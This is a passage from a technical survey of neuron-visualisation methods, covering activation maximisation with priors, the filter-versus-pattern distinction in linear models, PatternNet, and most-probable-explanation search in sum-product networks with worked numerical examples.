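The prompt c is a list of numbers that represents text inside the model, and the gradient reaches it through the steps of the diffusion process. The search optimises an average over many images, so no single image has to be extreme.

However, a prompt gives only coarse control over an image. If a neuron responds only to black and white stripes, the search might settle on something close to "zebra", and the diffusion model would add legs, a mane and grassland. Zhou and colleagues argue that many features inside a network are too fine-grained or too hard to put into words for any prompt to isolate them. Among all distributions of images that reach a given average activation, one stays closest to natural images. They prove that a prompt reaching the same average produces a distribution further from natural images,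 by at least the distance between that distribution and the closest one. They say this helps explain why the approach can succeed with output neurons, which stand for named classes, and fail with internal features.

Zhou and colleagues compared MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a vision model, at roughly similar activations. MACO scored higher on one automatic measure of image quality (0.42 against 0.33), and DiffExplainer scored higher on another (6.7 against 4.5). These results do not establish which method is more faithful, because both measures concern how an image looks and Zhou and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own.

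### A penalty as the logarithm of a prior

Montavon and colleagues' reasoning, which adds log p(x) to the log activation probability, also works in reverse. Any penalty R(x) defines a prior in which the probability of an image is proportional to exp(−λR(x)), provided that the total is finite. The logarithm of this prior is −λR(x) plus a constant, and the constant has no effect on which image is best. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is therefore the same as maximising

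log p(active | x) + log p(x)

if a(x) equals log p(active | x), again up to a constant. The result is the most likely activating input under the prior that the penalty implies, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori input.

| Change to the search | Implied prior |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Every image is equally probable |
| Squared length | Each pixel independently follows a bell curve with variance 1/(2λ) |
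| Total variation | Images with small differences between neighbouring pixels are more probable |
| Fixed frequency magnitudes | Only images with those magnitudes are possible, and all phases are equally probable |
| Generator code | Only images the generator can draw are possible, and short codes are more probable |

Speckle appears under the assumption in the first row, that every image is equally probable, because nothing then penalises it. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues sets out most of these correspondences and also treats the remaining hand-made remedies, such as jitter, as rough priors. Prompt search fits the scheme less neatly because it chooses a whole distribution of images.

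The correspondence is exact only if a(x) is the logarithm of a probability, but most searches maximise the raw activation. Class probabilities come from a formula called the softmax, which compares all the output neurons. Simonyan and colleagues avoided them because a search can raise one class's probability by suppressing the other classes. With two classes, scores of 3 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.95, but so do scores of −2 and −5. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less striking.

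The survey suggests that the trouble may have been numerical. The gradient of a softmax probability contains the probability as a factor, so with 1,000 classes and a starting probability of about 0.001, the steps are tiny. The gradient of the log probability has no such factor, and the survey reports that maximising the log probability works well. This changes what "active" means, because the picture now shows what makes the neuron stand out from the rest of its layer. A preliminary trial of this kind in the 2016 study by Nguyen and colleagues produced distinct patterns for Indian and African elephants, whose usual pictures were almost indistinguishable.

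Raw activations also have an arbitrary scale, so doubling a neuron's output halves the relative weight of the penalty. A researcher who then adjusts λ until the picture looks right is in effect choosing the prior by eye.

Even with a good prior, the most probable image may be unlike typical ones. Suppose each of the 154,587 numbers in an image independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is then all zeros, a uniform grey, but nearly every image drawn from this distribution has a vector length close to 393. Zhou and colleagues call this a typical-set mismatch and regard it as one reason a search can return images that activate the neuron strongly but don't resemble anything real.

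### Detail from the neuron and detail from the prior

The survey's warning that a visible feature may come from the prior applies even to simple penalties. Zhou and colleagues note that a total variation penalty can leave a picture too smooth. A viewer who knows about the penalty can allow for this. What a generator or diffusion model adds is harder to spot, because the fur, lighting and backgrounds it produces look like things a neuron might respond to.

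This problem weakens the opening argument of the 2016 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They argue that a photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't show whether the grass matters to the lawn mower neuron, but that one can be more confident it does if a synthetic image made for that neuron also contains grass. This is reasonable for a search over pixels that starts from noise, because grass would be unlikely to appear unless it raised the activation. But a generator trained on photographs may produce grass only because lawn mowers usually stand on it.

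They tested the objection by training three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered ones. For the first network they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They used the same generator throughout. Pictures generated for the altered-class neurons showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail respectively, while those for ordinary classes often looked natural.

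The experiment shows that the generator can produce unnatural images when these strongly activate a neuron. It is less informative about details that don't affect the neuron's activation. Each network had to distinguish ordinary classes from altered ones, so training favoured output neurons that responded to the alteration. If a neuron's activation didn't depend on colour, colour would not affect the search, and the generator could still fill in natural colours.

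For some classes, the generator often drew pictures that did not show the object in a standard view, such as a school bus at the edge of the frame or patches of a tabby cat's fur. Only 2 per cent of the training images of school buses showed a standard view, compared with 31 per cent for table lamps and 49 per cent for bramblings (a kind of finch). In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views from five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network. The neurons for the new classes then gave standard views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows. Since the generator was the same for both groups of classes, the difference in layout must come from the neurons. The experiment does not provide the same evidence that features common to every picture come from the neurons.

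Another reply is to test what the synthetic images suggest on real ones. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network produce the caption that a bird is sitting on a branch. The search returned branches without birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a photograph of one on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. Because this test used an edited photograph, it supports what the synthetic images suggested regardless of what the generator may have added to them.

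### The filter and the pattern

A linear neuron with two inputs makes it possible to work out exactly what a prior adds. The example comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned researchers about reading too much into the weights of a classifier. One sensor records a signal of interest s mixed with a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat. The other records only the disturbance:

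x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The neuron has weights w = (1, −1), so it computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the disturbance and recovers the signal s perfectly. The second input contains none of the signal. But among inputs of length 1, (0.71, −0.71) activates the neuron most, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the neuron detects something that makes the second input negative.

If s and d are independent with mean 0, and s has variance 1 and d has variance v, we can find the average input at a given activation. The activation equals s, so when it is 1, the first input averages 1 and the second averages 0, because d is independent of s. The average input therefore lies along (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call the weights the filter and this direction the pattern.

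The pattern follows from the filter and the covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how much each input varies and how much each pair of inputs varies together. Here its rows are (1 + v, v) and (v, v), so

Σw = ((1 + v) − v, v − v) = (1, 0)

For any linear neuron, the pattern is Σw divided by the variance of the activation, where Σw is the covariance of each input with the activation. Brain-imaging researchers call this conversion from weights to pattern the Haufe transformation, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from connections in the brain.

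A search can return either direction, depending on its prior. With a penalty on the squared length, it returns a multiple of w. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and covariance Σ changes the objective to

w·x − (λ/2) xᵀΣ⁻¹x

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. The gradient is w − λΣ⁻¹x, which is zero at x = Σw/λ. The search now returns (1, 0), the pattern. The neuron and the search procedure are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about the inputs has changed.

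The strongest input can be a common one. Every input with activation 1 has the form (1 + d, d), and the shortest of them is (0.5, −0.5), where d is −0.5. If the disturbance varies widely, this input is ordinary, and so is (1.5, 0.5), which gives the same activation with a positive second input. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from (0.5, −0.5) that the second input is usually negative when the activation is 1.

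The filter can change even when the signal does not. If the second sensor recorded 2d instead of d, the neuron's weights would have to be (1, −0.5), but the pattern would still be (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues also construct a classifier whose weight on an uninformative input is twice the weight on the informative one. The informative input alone correlates at 0.83 with the correct class, and using the other input to cancel noise raises this to 0.92.

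For a first-layer neuron in an image network, Σw is mainly a smoother version of w. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so multiplying by Σ blends each weight with those around it, roughly as a blur would. A smoothness penalty is a crude substitute for Σ⁻¹, so researchers who added one to make their pictures recognisable were also moving the search from the filter, w, towards the pattern, Σw.

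The filter is sometimes a better picture than the pattern. Consider a neuron that depends only on the first of two inputs, so that w = (1, 0), and suppose that each input has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The pattern is Σw = (1, 0.8), which includes an input that has no effect on the neuron. This is the simplest case of the problem with the lawn mower's grass, and here the filter describes the neuron correctly.

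The filter predicts how the activation changes when someone changes an input, so it is the one needed for editing an image to control the neuron. In the heartbeat example, raising x₂ by 1 and leaving x₁ alone lowers the activation by 1, because the weight on x₂ is −1. To find out what is usually present when the neuron is active, one needs the pattern, which predicts how naturally occurring inputs differ as the activation rises. In this example, x₁ is larger and x₂ is, on average, unchanged.

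### What PatternNet measured in deep networks

If the only noise in a neuron's inputs is unstructured, with no disturbance shared between inputs, the best filter points in the same direction as the pattern. How much the distinction between filter and pattern matters in a deep network therefore has to be measured. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Dumitru Erhan, who had led the 2009 comparison, was a co-author.

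They scored a direction by how well it accounted for a neuron's activation. For each input, they estimated the part that carries the signal, assuming that it lies along the chosen direction, and subtracted this estimate. They then found the weighted sum of the remainder that best predicted the activation. The score was 1 minus the correlation between this sum and the activation, so it was higher when the remainder predicted the activation less well.

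In the heartbeat example with v = 1, the filter direction gives the estimate (s/2, −s/2) and leaves s/2 + d in both inputs. This remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with the activation, so the filter scores 0.55. The pattern gives the estimate (s, 0), leaves d in both inputs and scores 1.

Most neurons in VGG-16 take the previous layer's activations as input, not pixels. Kindermans and colleagues estimated the patterns from one half of the training images, fitted the predictors on the other half and computed the scores on 50,000 further images. The patterns scored much higher than the weights in every layer. The weights captured some of the signal in the first layer, which suggests that filters and patterns are similar there, but in higher layers they did not score much better than random directions.

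Those scores are high partly because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by optimising this criterion. The weights' low scores are more informative, and suggest that most neurons beyond the first layer use much of their weight to cancel structured disturbances, as the heartbeat neuron does.

A neuron with a ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, so its weights only need to cancel the disturbances that occur when the sum is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore refined the method by estimating separate patterns for positive and negative sums. Separate patterns worked about as well as a single pattern in all but one of the convolutional layers, and clearly better in the final layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer.

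PatternNet, which builds on these estimates, explains a neuron's response to a single photograph. It runs the backward calculation that normally gives the gradient, but uses each neuron's pattern in place of its weights. The result shows which parts of the photograph carried the signal, not what the neuron responds to in general.

To test the estimates on the whole network, Kindermans and colleagues used them to rank 9×9-pixel patches by their contribution to the network's answer. They replaced up to 100 patches, highest-ranked first, each with its average colour, and recorded how fast the network's confidence in its original answer fell. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the separate patterns for positive and negative sums, and slowest with a random order. The single linear pattern, which had scored well on individual convolutional neurons, did worse than the plain weights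 in this test.

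## Networks in which every neuron is a probability distribution, 2011 to 2016

An image classifier contains no model of which images are common, so researchers who wanted a prior for activation maximisation had to add one separately. The deep belief net in the 2009 comparison did contain such a model, but Erhan and colleagues could explore it only by drawing a slow chain of samples. *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2011) introduced a network that calculates the exact probability of an input in a single pass. The input that most activates a neuron in this network is also the most likely input under that neuron's distribution, but finding it turned out to be harder than it first appeared.

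A probabilistic model typically gives each input a score, then divides it by the partition function, the total score of all possible inputs. This sum is too large to compute in most models. For a digit image with 784 black-or-white pixels, it has 2⁷⁸⁴ terms. However, it involves only additions and multiplications, so the distributive law can sometimes shorten it. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd can be written as (a + b)(c + d), and a product of 784 such brackets takes only 784 additions to evaluate. To make the sum computable, Poon and Domingos proposed learning a model that is in the short form from the start.

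### Sums, products and scopes

A sum-product network (SPN) has three kinds of neuron, usually called nodes:

- A leaf is a simple distribution, usually over one input variable. For example, it might give a pixel a probability of 0.9 of being on.
- A product node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed into it, which are its children. It treats them as independent parts of the input.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. This is a mixture: it describes inputs produced by picking one child at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then drawing from that child's distribution.

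The top node, or root, outputs the probability of the whole input. In a small SPN over two binary variables, X and Y, the root might be a sum node with three children, A, B and C. Each child is a product of one leaf for X and one for Y.

| Component | Weight | P(X = 0) | P(Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Component A always produces (1,1), while B and C usually produce (0,0).

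A node's scope is the set of input variables below it. Two rules about scopes guarantee that the network computes probabilities correctly. Completeness, also called smoothness, requires all the children of a sum node to have the same scope. Decomposability requires the children of a product node to have no variables in common.

Breaking either rule can produce a node whose values do not add up to 1. An equal mixture of a distribution over X and a distribution over Y is incomplete, and its values at the four possible inputs add up to 2. A product of two leaves for the same variable is not decomposable. If one leaf gives X = 1 a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3, the products are 0.18 for X = 1 and 0.28 for X = 0, which add up to 0.46.

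Poon and Domingos originally used a weaker rule than decomposability, called consistency, which lets the children of a product node share a variable as long as it does not appear as "on" under one child and "off" under another. In *On Theoretical Properties of Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2015) proved that little is lost by requiring decomposability, because any complete and consistent SPN has a decomposable equivalent whose number of nodes grows at most with the square of the original number. They also proved that requiring the weights of each sum node to add to 1 excludes no distributions.

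With these rules, every node is a proper probability distribution over its scope. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, proves this from the bottom up, starting with the leaves, which are distributions by definition. A product of distributions over separate variables is a distribution in which those variables are independent, and a weighted average of distributions over the same variables is a mixture. The independence holds only within a product node. In the example, X and Y are independent within each component but not in the network as a whole, where the probability that Y = 0 is 0.51 overall and 0.85 given that X = 0.

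### Calculating probabilities in one pass

Evaluating the example at (0,0) starts at the leaves. Component A gives 0 × 0 = 0, B gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and C gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The root then gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.432.

Computing the marginal probability that X = 0, whatever the value of Y, takes just as little work. Every leaf for Y outputs 1, so A, B and C output 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the root outputs 0.51. This equals the sum of the probabilities of the two inputs with X = 0, which are 0.432 for (0,0) and 0.078 for (0,1).

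The shortcut works because the sum over Y can be moved down through the network to the leaves. At a sum node, summing the mixture over Y gives the same result as summing each child over Y and then mixing the results. At a product node, decomposability ensures that only one child depends on Y, so the other children are constants. At the leaves for Y, the probabilities add up to 1. One pass can sum out any number of variables, in time proportional to the number of connections. A conditional probability takes two passes, one for the numerator of a ratio and one for the denominator. For example, P(Y = 0 | X = 0) is 0.432/0.51, or about 0.85. An ordinary classifier needs a value for every input, so it has no comparable way to leave a pixel unspecified.

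The backward pass also gives exact probabilities. Suppose each leaf is a weighted sum of two indicators, such as [Y = 0] and [Y = 1], of which one is 1 and the other 0. The derivative of the root with respect to [Y = 0] is then the probability of the same input with Y changed to 0. At (1,1) this derivative is 0.078, the probability of (1,0). One backward pass therefore gives the exact effect of changing any single variable, whereas the gradient in activation maximisation describes only the effect of very small changes.

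### The same calculation as a neural network

Vergari and colleagues rewrite an SPN as a neural network with layers similar to the standard formula h(x) = σ(Wx + b):

sum layer: S(x) = log(Wx)

product layer: S(x) = exp(Px)

W contains the weights of the sum nodes, with zeros where two nodes are not connected. P contains a 1 for each connection and a 0 elsewhere. The product layer receives logarithms, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. For component B, the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.8 are about −0.11 and −0.22. Their sum is about −0.33, and the exponential of this is 0.72. The sum layer receives probabilities and outputs logarithms. The logarithm and exponential take the place of σ, and there is no bias b.

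Logarithms also keep the numbers manageable. If each of 784 pixels has its most likely value with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the most likely image has a probability of about 10⁻³⁶. An activation this low can still be the highest a neuron can produce, so comparing the activations of neurons whose scopes differ in size makes little sense.

The matrices W and P contain mostly zeros because decomposability rules out full connectivity. Vergari and colleagues reject a comparison with convolutional networks, because the connections need not join neighbouring pixels and the SPNs they trained do not treat a shifted image like the original. The heartbeat neuron in the previous section cancels a disturbance by subtracting one input from another, but a sum node cannot do this because its weights are never negative.

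### Why the strongest input is also the most likely

In the deep belief net of 2009, a neuron's activation represented p(active | x), the probability that the neuron is on given the input. In an SPN, a node's activation is p(x | active), the probability that the node generates x when it is active. To generate an input, the network starts at the top and each sum node picks one child. A node is active if these choices lead to it. Maximising the activation gives the most likely activating input directly, without the division by p(x) that made the 2009 search favour rare images. The search also doesn't need to limit the input's length, because the probabilities add up to 1.

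The following table shows what each component contributes to the probability of each input, which is the component's activation multiplied by its weight.

| Input | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| (1,1) | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.412 |

Component B's strongest input is (0,0), which it generates 72 per cent of the time. But when (0,0) occurs, the chance that B generated it is only 0.216/0.432, or 50 per cent. For (0,1), the chance is 0.054/0.078, or 69 per cent. A neuron that output p(active | x) for component B would therefore have (0,1) as its strongest input, even though B generates (0,1) only 18 per cent of the time.

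The strongest and most likely inputs coincide in an SPN because "activation" means something different there. The resulting picture of B shows what B typically produces, but not what distinguishes B from its neighbours, since component C has exactly the same strongest input.

### Tracing the winning branches

Poon and Domingos gave a fast procedure for finding the most probable explanation (MPE), which is the most probable assignment to all the unobserved variables given the observed ones. The procedure replaces every sum with a maximum.

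1. Turn each sum node into a max node, which outputs its largest weighted child instead of the total.
2. Give each leaf for an observed variable the probability of the observed value. Give every other leaf its highest probability.
3. Evaluate the network from the leaves to the top.
4. Go back down from the top. At a max node, follow the child with the largest weighted value. At a product node, follow every child. At a leaf, read off the most likely value.

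This procedure can fill in the missing part of an image when some pixels are observed, or visualise a neuron when none are. The search can start at any node instead of the root, because a node and everything below it form an SPN of their own. The search has no learning rate, random starting image or stopping rule.

Vergari and colleagues describe a version that sets the leaves for unobserved variables to 1. This gives the same result if every leaf is an indicator. With leaves like those in the example, this version compares only the weights along each branch and ignores the probability each leaf gives its most likely value.

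The procedure is always sound at a product node, because the children share no variables and their best values can be combined. Errors arise at the sum nodes. In the example, A's best weighted value is 0.4, while B and C each reach 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.216. The search follows A and returns (1,1), whose total probability is 0.412. But the most likely input is (0,0), at 0.432. The search misses it because B and C each contribute half of that probability, and a max node counts only one of them.

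The error can be much larger. Suppose a neuron has ten components with weight 0.09 each, and each produces the same image half the time and its own variations otherwise. An eleventh component, with weight 0.1, always produces a different image. The shared image has a probability of at least 0.45, but each component's branch to it scores only 0.045, so the search returns the eleventh component's image, which scores 0.1. The search therefore tends to return a rigid shape from one component even when a shape that several components share is more probable.

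If a single sum node has K children, each a product of leaves, the returned input is at least 1/K as probable as the most probable input. This is because the probability of the most probable input is a sum of K terms, none of which can exceed the winning score. The bound is almost useless for a deep network because, as Poon and Domingos point out, such a network can represent a mixture with exponentially many components.

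Another method is to choose the most likely value of each variable separately, using marginal probabilities. In the example, X = 0 and Y = 0 each have a probability of 0.51, so this method correctly gives (0,0). But it fails in a three-variable example from the survey *Sum-product networks* (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, 2020), in which C is known to be true. Separately, A (0.57) and B (0.68) are each more likely to be false, yet the most probable combination has A true and B false.

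### What the original claim covered

Poon and Domingos said that their procedure can be proved to find the MPE in any decomposable SPN, but they defined the MPE over both the input variables and the hidden choices made at the sum nodes. By that definition, the answer in the example is correct, because the most probable pair of an input and a component is (1,1) with A, at 0.4, compared with 0.216 for (0,0) with either B or C. Someone visualising a neuron wants the most likely input whichever component produced it, and finding that input requires adding the contributions of B and C.

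In *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016) found a further gap in the original account. In a deep network, some hidden choices may not arise, depending on earlier ones. Suppose we rearrange the example so that the root chooses A with weight 0.4 or a new sum node D with weight 0.6, and D chooses B or C with weights of 0.5 each. The probabilities of all four inputs stay the same. But D makes no choice when the root chooses A, and the model does not specify the probabilities of D's options under that condition.

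Peharz and colleagues fixed this by adding a "twin" sum node that supplies the missing probabilities, and they called the result an augmented SPN. They showed that the original procedure acts as if each twin gave one arbitrary option a probability of 1. In the rearranged example, this leaves A's score at 0.4, so the search still returns (1,1). If the twin gives B and C equal probabilities, A's score falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The scores of B and C stay at 0.216, so the search now returns (0,0).

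The answer can thus depend on a setting that does not affect the probability of any input. The original setting favours shallow branches, because each extra sum node on a deeper branch multiplies that branch's score by another weight, usually below 1. Peharz and colleagues call this low-depth bias. They describe equal probabilities as somewhat fairer, but note that using them penalises simple branches as much as possible.

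They also measured how often the procedure finds the most likely input. They built SPNs for square grids of 4, 9 and 16 binary variables, drew 100 sets of random weights under each of three settings, and found the correct answers by trying every input. The table shows the original procedure's results across the three settings. The last column converts their average difference in log probability into a ratio.

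| Variables | Correct answers out of 100 | Typical probability relative to the best input |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 to 72 | 90 to 94% |
| 9 | 6 to 32 | 63 to 73% |
| 16 | 1 to 5 | 47 to 51% |

The search almost never found the best 16-variable input, and the input it found was typically about half as probable. It may do worse on a digit image, which has 49 times as many variables, though these networks had random weights and components learned from data may overlap less. Peharz and colleagues advise caution because the distributions they tested were all rather similar. Using equal probabilities at the twins did slightly worse on average. Both versions always found the best combination of input and hidden choices under their own settings, as the theory predicts.

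### Why no fast method always works

Peharz and colleagues explain that finding the MPE over the inputs alone is NP-hard in general. A method that solved every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size could also be used to solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Their argument builds on an earlier result about naive Bayes, a simple model in which the observed variables are independent given a hidden class. Finding the most probable values of those variables, after summing over the class, was already known to be NP-hard. Summing over the class produces a mixture of products of leaves, which is an SPN with a single sum node, so the naive Bayes problem is the MPE problem for that SPN. MPE is therefore hard even in SPNs with one sum node, which shows that the difficulty does not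 come from depth.

This describes the worst case, and many individual neurons are easy. A product of leaves has an exact answer. The search is also correct when all the components of a mixture have the same most likely input, as in the example Poon and Domingos use to introduce SPNs. A neuron whose scope contains ten binary pixels has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a computer can evaluate them all.

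### Selective networks

The procedure is exact if every sum node is selective, meaning that, for every complete input, at most one of its children has a value above zero. An SPN whose sum nodes are all selective is also called selective. Researchers in probabilistic circuits, the broader family that includes SPNs, call this property determinism.

At a selective node, the total of the weighted children equals the largest of them, because the rest are zero. This allows the two maximisations to change places:

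maxₓ Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ(x) = maxₓ maxⱼ wⱼSⱼ(x) = maxⱼ wⱼ maxₓ Sⱼ(x)

A max node computes the right-hand side from the best inputs of its children. Without selectivity, the first equality fails because that step drops the smaller terms of the sum. Peharz and colleagues apply this argument at each sum node in turn to prove that the procedure finds the exact maximum in any selective SPN.

The original example is not selective, because B and C can both produce every input. A selective SPN with the same probabilities could first split on the value of X, with a weight of 0.51 for X = 0 and 0.49 for X = 1. The probability of Y = 0 given X = 0 is 0.847, and the probability of Y = 1 given X = 1 is 0.841. The search now compares 0.51 × 0.847 = 0.432 with 0.49 × 0.841 = 0.412 and correctly returns (0,0).

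París and colleagues show that a sum node is always selective if each of its children corresponds to a different value of one input variable, as here, so one can sometimes recognise a selective SPN from its connections alone. Selectivity also simplifies training, because the best weights are the proportions of training examples that pass through each branch.

### What selectivity costs

Rewriting the example was easy because it has only two variables. A network that has to branch on each of 784 pixels in turn can have as many as 2⁷⁸⁴ branches, unless many of them are similar enough to merge. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, then no fast method can turn every SPN into a selective one with the same distribution, because running the max procedure on the result would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Small selective equivalents may still exist, but finding them cannot always be easy.

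Selectivity also rules out mixtures of bell curves over the same variables, a very common kind of model, because a bell curve is never exactly zero. To be selective, such a mixture would need each component to be cut off where another begins. As Vergari and colleagues explain, learning algorithms often create sum nodes by clustering similar training examples. The clusters' distributions can overlap, and if a handwritten 3 could belong to either of two clusters, the sum node is not selective.

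Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, note that structural restrictions often make circuits less expressive. Peharz adds that circuits can represent any distribution in principle, but that some distributions that other models represent compactly would need an exponentially large circuit. These remarks are about structural restrictions in general, including decomposability, and do not isolate the effect of selectivity.

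The restrictions may also help explain why SPNs have not replaced ordinary networks. París and colleagues report that in 2012 an SPN reached 84 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. This was among the best results at the time, but by 2020 ordinary deep networks had reached 99.3 per cent. SPNs had come close to ordinary networks on simpler images such as handwritten digits, and handled missing pixels much better. Finding the exact most likely input for an SPN neuron would still not explain the neurons of an ordinary classifier.

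### Approximate and exact solvers

Mei and colleagues, whose work París and colleagues describe, proposed a simple improvement called K-Best Tree, which can keep more than one candidate. It finds the K highest-scoring sets of branches, reads off an input from each, evaluates these inputs in the original SPN and returns the most probable one. With K = 1, this is the original procedure. With K = 2, the candidates in the example are (1,1) from A and (0,0) from either B or C. Their full probabilities are 0.412 and 0.432, so the method returns (0,0), which is correct.

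The extra candidates have to come from different branches. Changing one variable at a time would not improve the original answer here, because both inputs that differ from (1,1) in one variable have a probability of only 0.078. Gradient ascent has the same problem with local maxima. Augmenting the network and then dropping the hidden choices is not a general solution either. París and colleagues cite a proof by Park that the result can be far less probable than the true best input.

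Mei and colleagues also developed an exact solver for general SPNs. The worst case is still hard, but they found exact answers for networks with up to 1,000 variables and 150,000 connections. That is more variables than a 784-pixel digit image has. According to Suresh and colleagues, researchers have since trained much larger circuits, with hundreds of millions of parameters. Suresh and colleagues still list determinism as the property that, added to smoothness and decomposability, makes the search for the most probable input tractable.

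## Pictures of neurons in sum-product networks, from 2016

The max-product search often misses the most likely input, but it is fast enough to run on every neuron of a network. Vergari and colleagues used it this way in a 2016 preprint, which they revised for a journal in 2018. They start from the activation maximisation formula of 2009 and replace its gradient search with the most probable explanation (MPE) of each node:

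x* = the x that maximises S(x), over the pixels in the node's scope

Here S(x) is the node's activation. A single upward pass through the network prepares the search for all the nodes, and each picture then needs only a walk down from its own node. This pass sets every leaf to 1 in the preprint, but in the journal version Vergari and colleagues set each leaf to its highest probability.

### Fifteen networks and how they were learned

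The experiments used five collections of small images in which every pixel is either on or off.

| Dataset | Image size | Training images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 28×28 | 1,000 | Wide and tall rectangles |
| Convex | 28×28 | 6,666 | Convex and concave shapes |
| Letters | 16×8 | 32,152 | Handwritten letters |
| Silhouettes | 28×28 | 4,100 | Objects of 101 kinds |
| Digits | 28×28 | 50,000 | Handwritten digits from MNIST |

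The learning algorithm treats the training set as a table with a row for each image and a column for each pixel. It tests whether the columns fall into two statistically independent groups. If they do, it splits the table into those groups and creates a product node. Otherwise it splits the rows into two clusters of similar images and creates a sum node, whose weights are the proportions of images in the clusters. It repeats these steps on the smaller tables, and when too few images remain, it treats the remaining pixels as independent. Each node therefore describes some of the pixels in some of the images. The algorithm doesn't use the images' labels or the positions of the pixels.

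Vergari and colleagues learned three networks from each dataset by stopping the splitting at 500, 100 or 50 images. The smallest network for rectangles has 15 sum and product nodes, and the largest for digits has 31,420. In every network, at least 80 per cent of all nodes, including leaves, have a scope of only one to three pixels.

In an ordinary deep network, later layers usually respond to more complex features. Depth is a poor guide to complexity in these SPNs because nodes at the same depth can have very different scopes. Vergari and colleagues therefore grouped the nodes by the number of pixels in their scope. Small scopes have two or three pixels, medium scopes have up to 100 (or up to 50 for letters), and large scopes have more.

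### From blobs to whole shapes

For the journal version, Vergari and colleagues picked nine nodes at random from each group in the largest networks for letters, silhouettes and digits. In their pictures, black pixels are on, white pixels are off, and red pixels are outside the node's scope. Nodes with small scopes appear as blobs of a few pixels, those with medium scopes as strokes and pieces of contour, and those with large scopes as whole shapes with some of the background.

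The outline of a scope is sometimes recognisable without the black and white pattern inside it. One scope in the silhouette network forms an octagon, and some in the digit network form pen strokes. Most scopes consist of neighbouring pixels, although the algorithm received no information about which pixels were neighbours. The compact scopes therefore reflect real dependencies in the images.

Two of the nine medium silhouette pictures are identical. Vergari and colleagues suggest that one belongs to a sum node and the other to the child selected by the max-product search. This must happen throughout the network, because the search at a sum node always returns the picture of the child it selects. In the largest digit network, 10,472 of the 31,420 sum and product nodes are sum nodes, and each shares its picture with a child, so the picture cannot be specific to that node.

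Vergari and colleagues checked whether nodes with large scopes had merely memorised training images by placing each picture beside the training image nearest to it. The pictures were not exact copies, the only kind of memorisation this comparison rules out, but they looked very specialised. This is unsurprising because the network keeps splitting until fewer than 50 images remain, so a picture of a whole shape may show what a few dozen similar images have in common.

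The pictures were hard to interpret for the rectangle dataset, where the scopes did not form compact groups of pixels. Vergari and colleagues attribute this to the varying positions of the rectangles, whereas the letters, silhouettes and digits are centred. Unlike a convolutional neuron, an SPN node is tied to particular pixels, so the network needs separate nodes for each position. Position seems a better explanation than dataset size, because although the rectangle dataset is the smallest, the silhouettes gave readable pictures with only 4,100 training images spread over 101 classes.

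The learning algorithm also affects what the pictures look like and can make them easier or harder to read. Geh, in *Visualizing Generative Sum-Product Networks on Image Reconstruction*, compared two algorithms on greyscale images, including four categories of object at 100×100 pixels. Geh coloured the scope of each child of a product node differently and displayed the child's approximate most likely pattern. An algorithm that clusters pixels produced deep networks, and on photographs of faces its regions picked out the eyes, nose and mouth. The other algorithm, adapted by Vergari and colleagues, produced shallower networks with fragmented scopes on the object images. Geh suspects that its approximate test of independence caused this.

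### Low activations along an object's outline

The pictures show each node's preferred input. Vergari and colleagues also show how the nodes respond to an actual image by mapping their activations back onto its pixels. They give each pixel the average activation of all the nodes whose scope contains it. If they used the sum instead, pixels that belong to many scopes would look more active just because more nodes were counted.

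The activations tend to be lowest near the outline of the object. An SPN node outputs a probability, and pixels near an outline differ from one image to the next, so any particular pattern there is less probable than a blank patch in an empty corner. In an ordinary network, a neuron that detects an edge is usually most active when the edge is present. Vergari and colleagues interpret the low values as marking the places where an image departs from the average.

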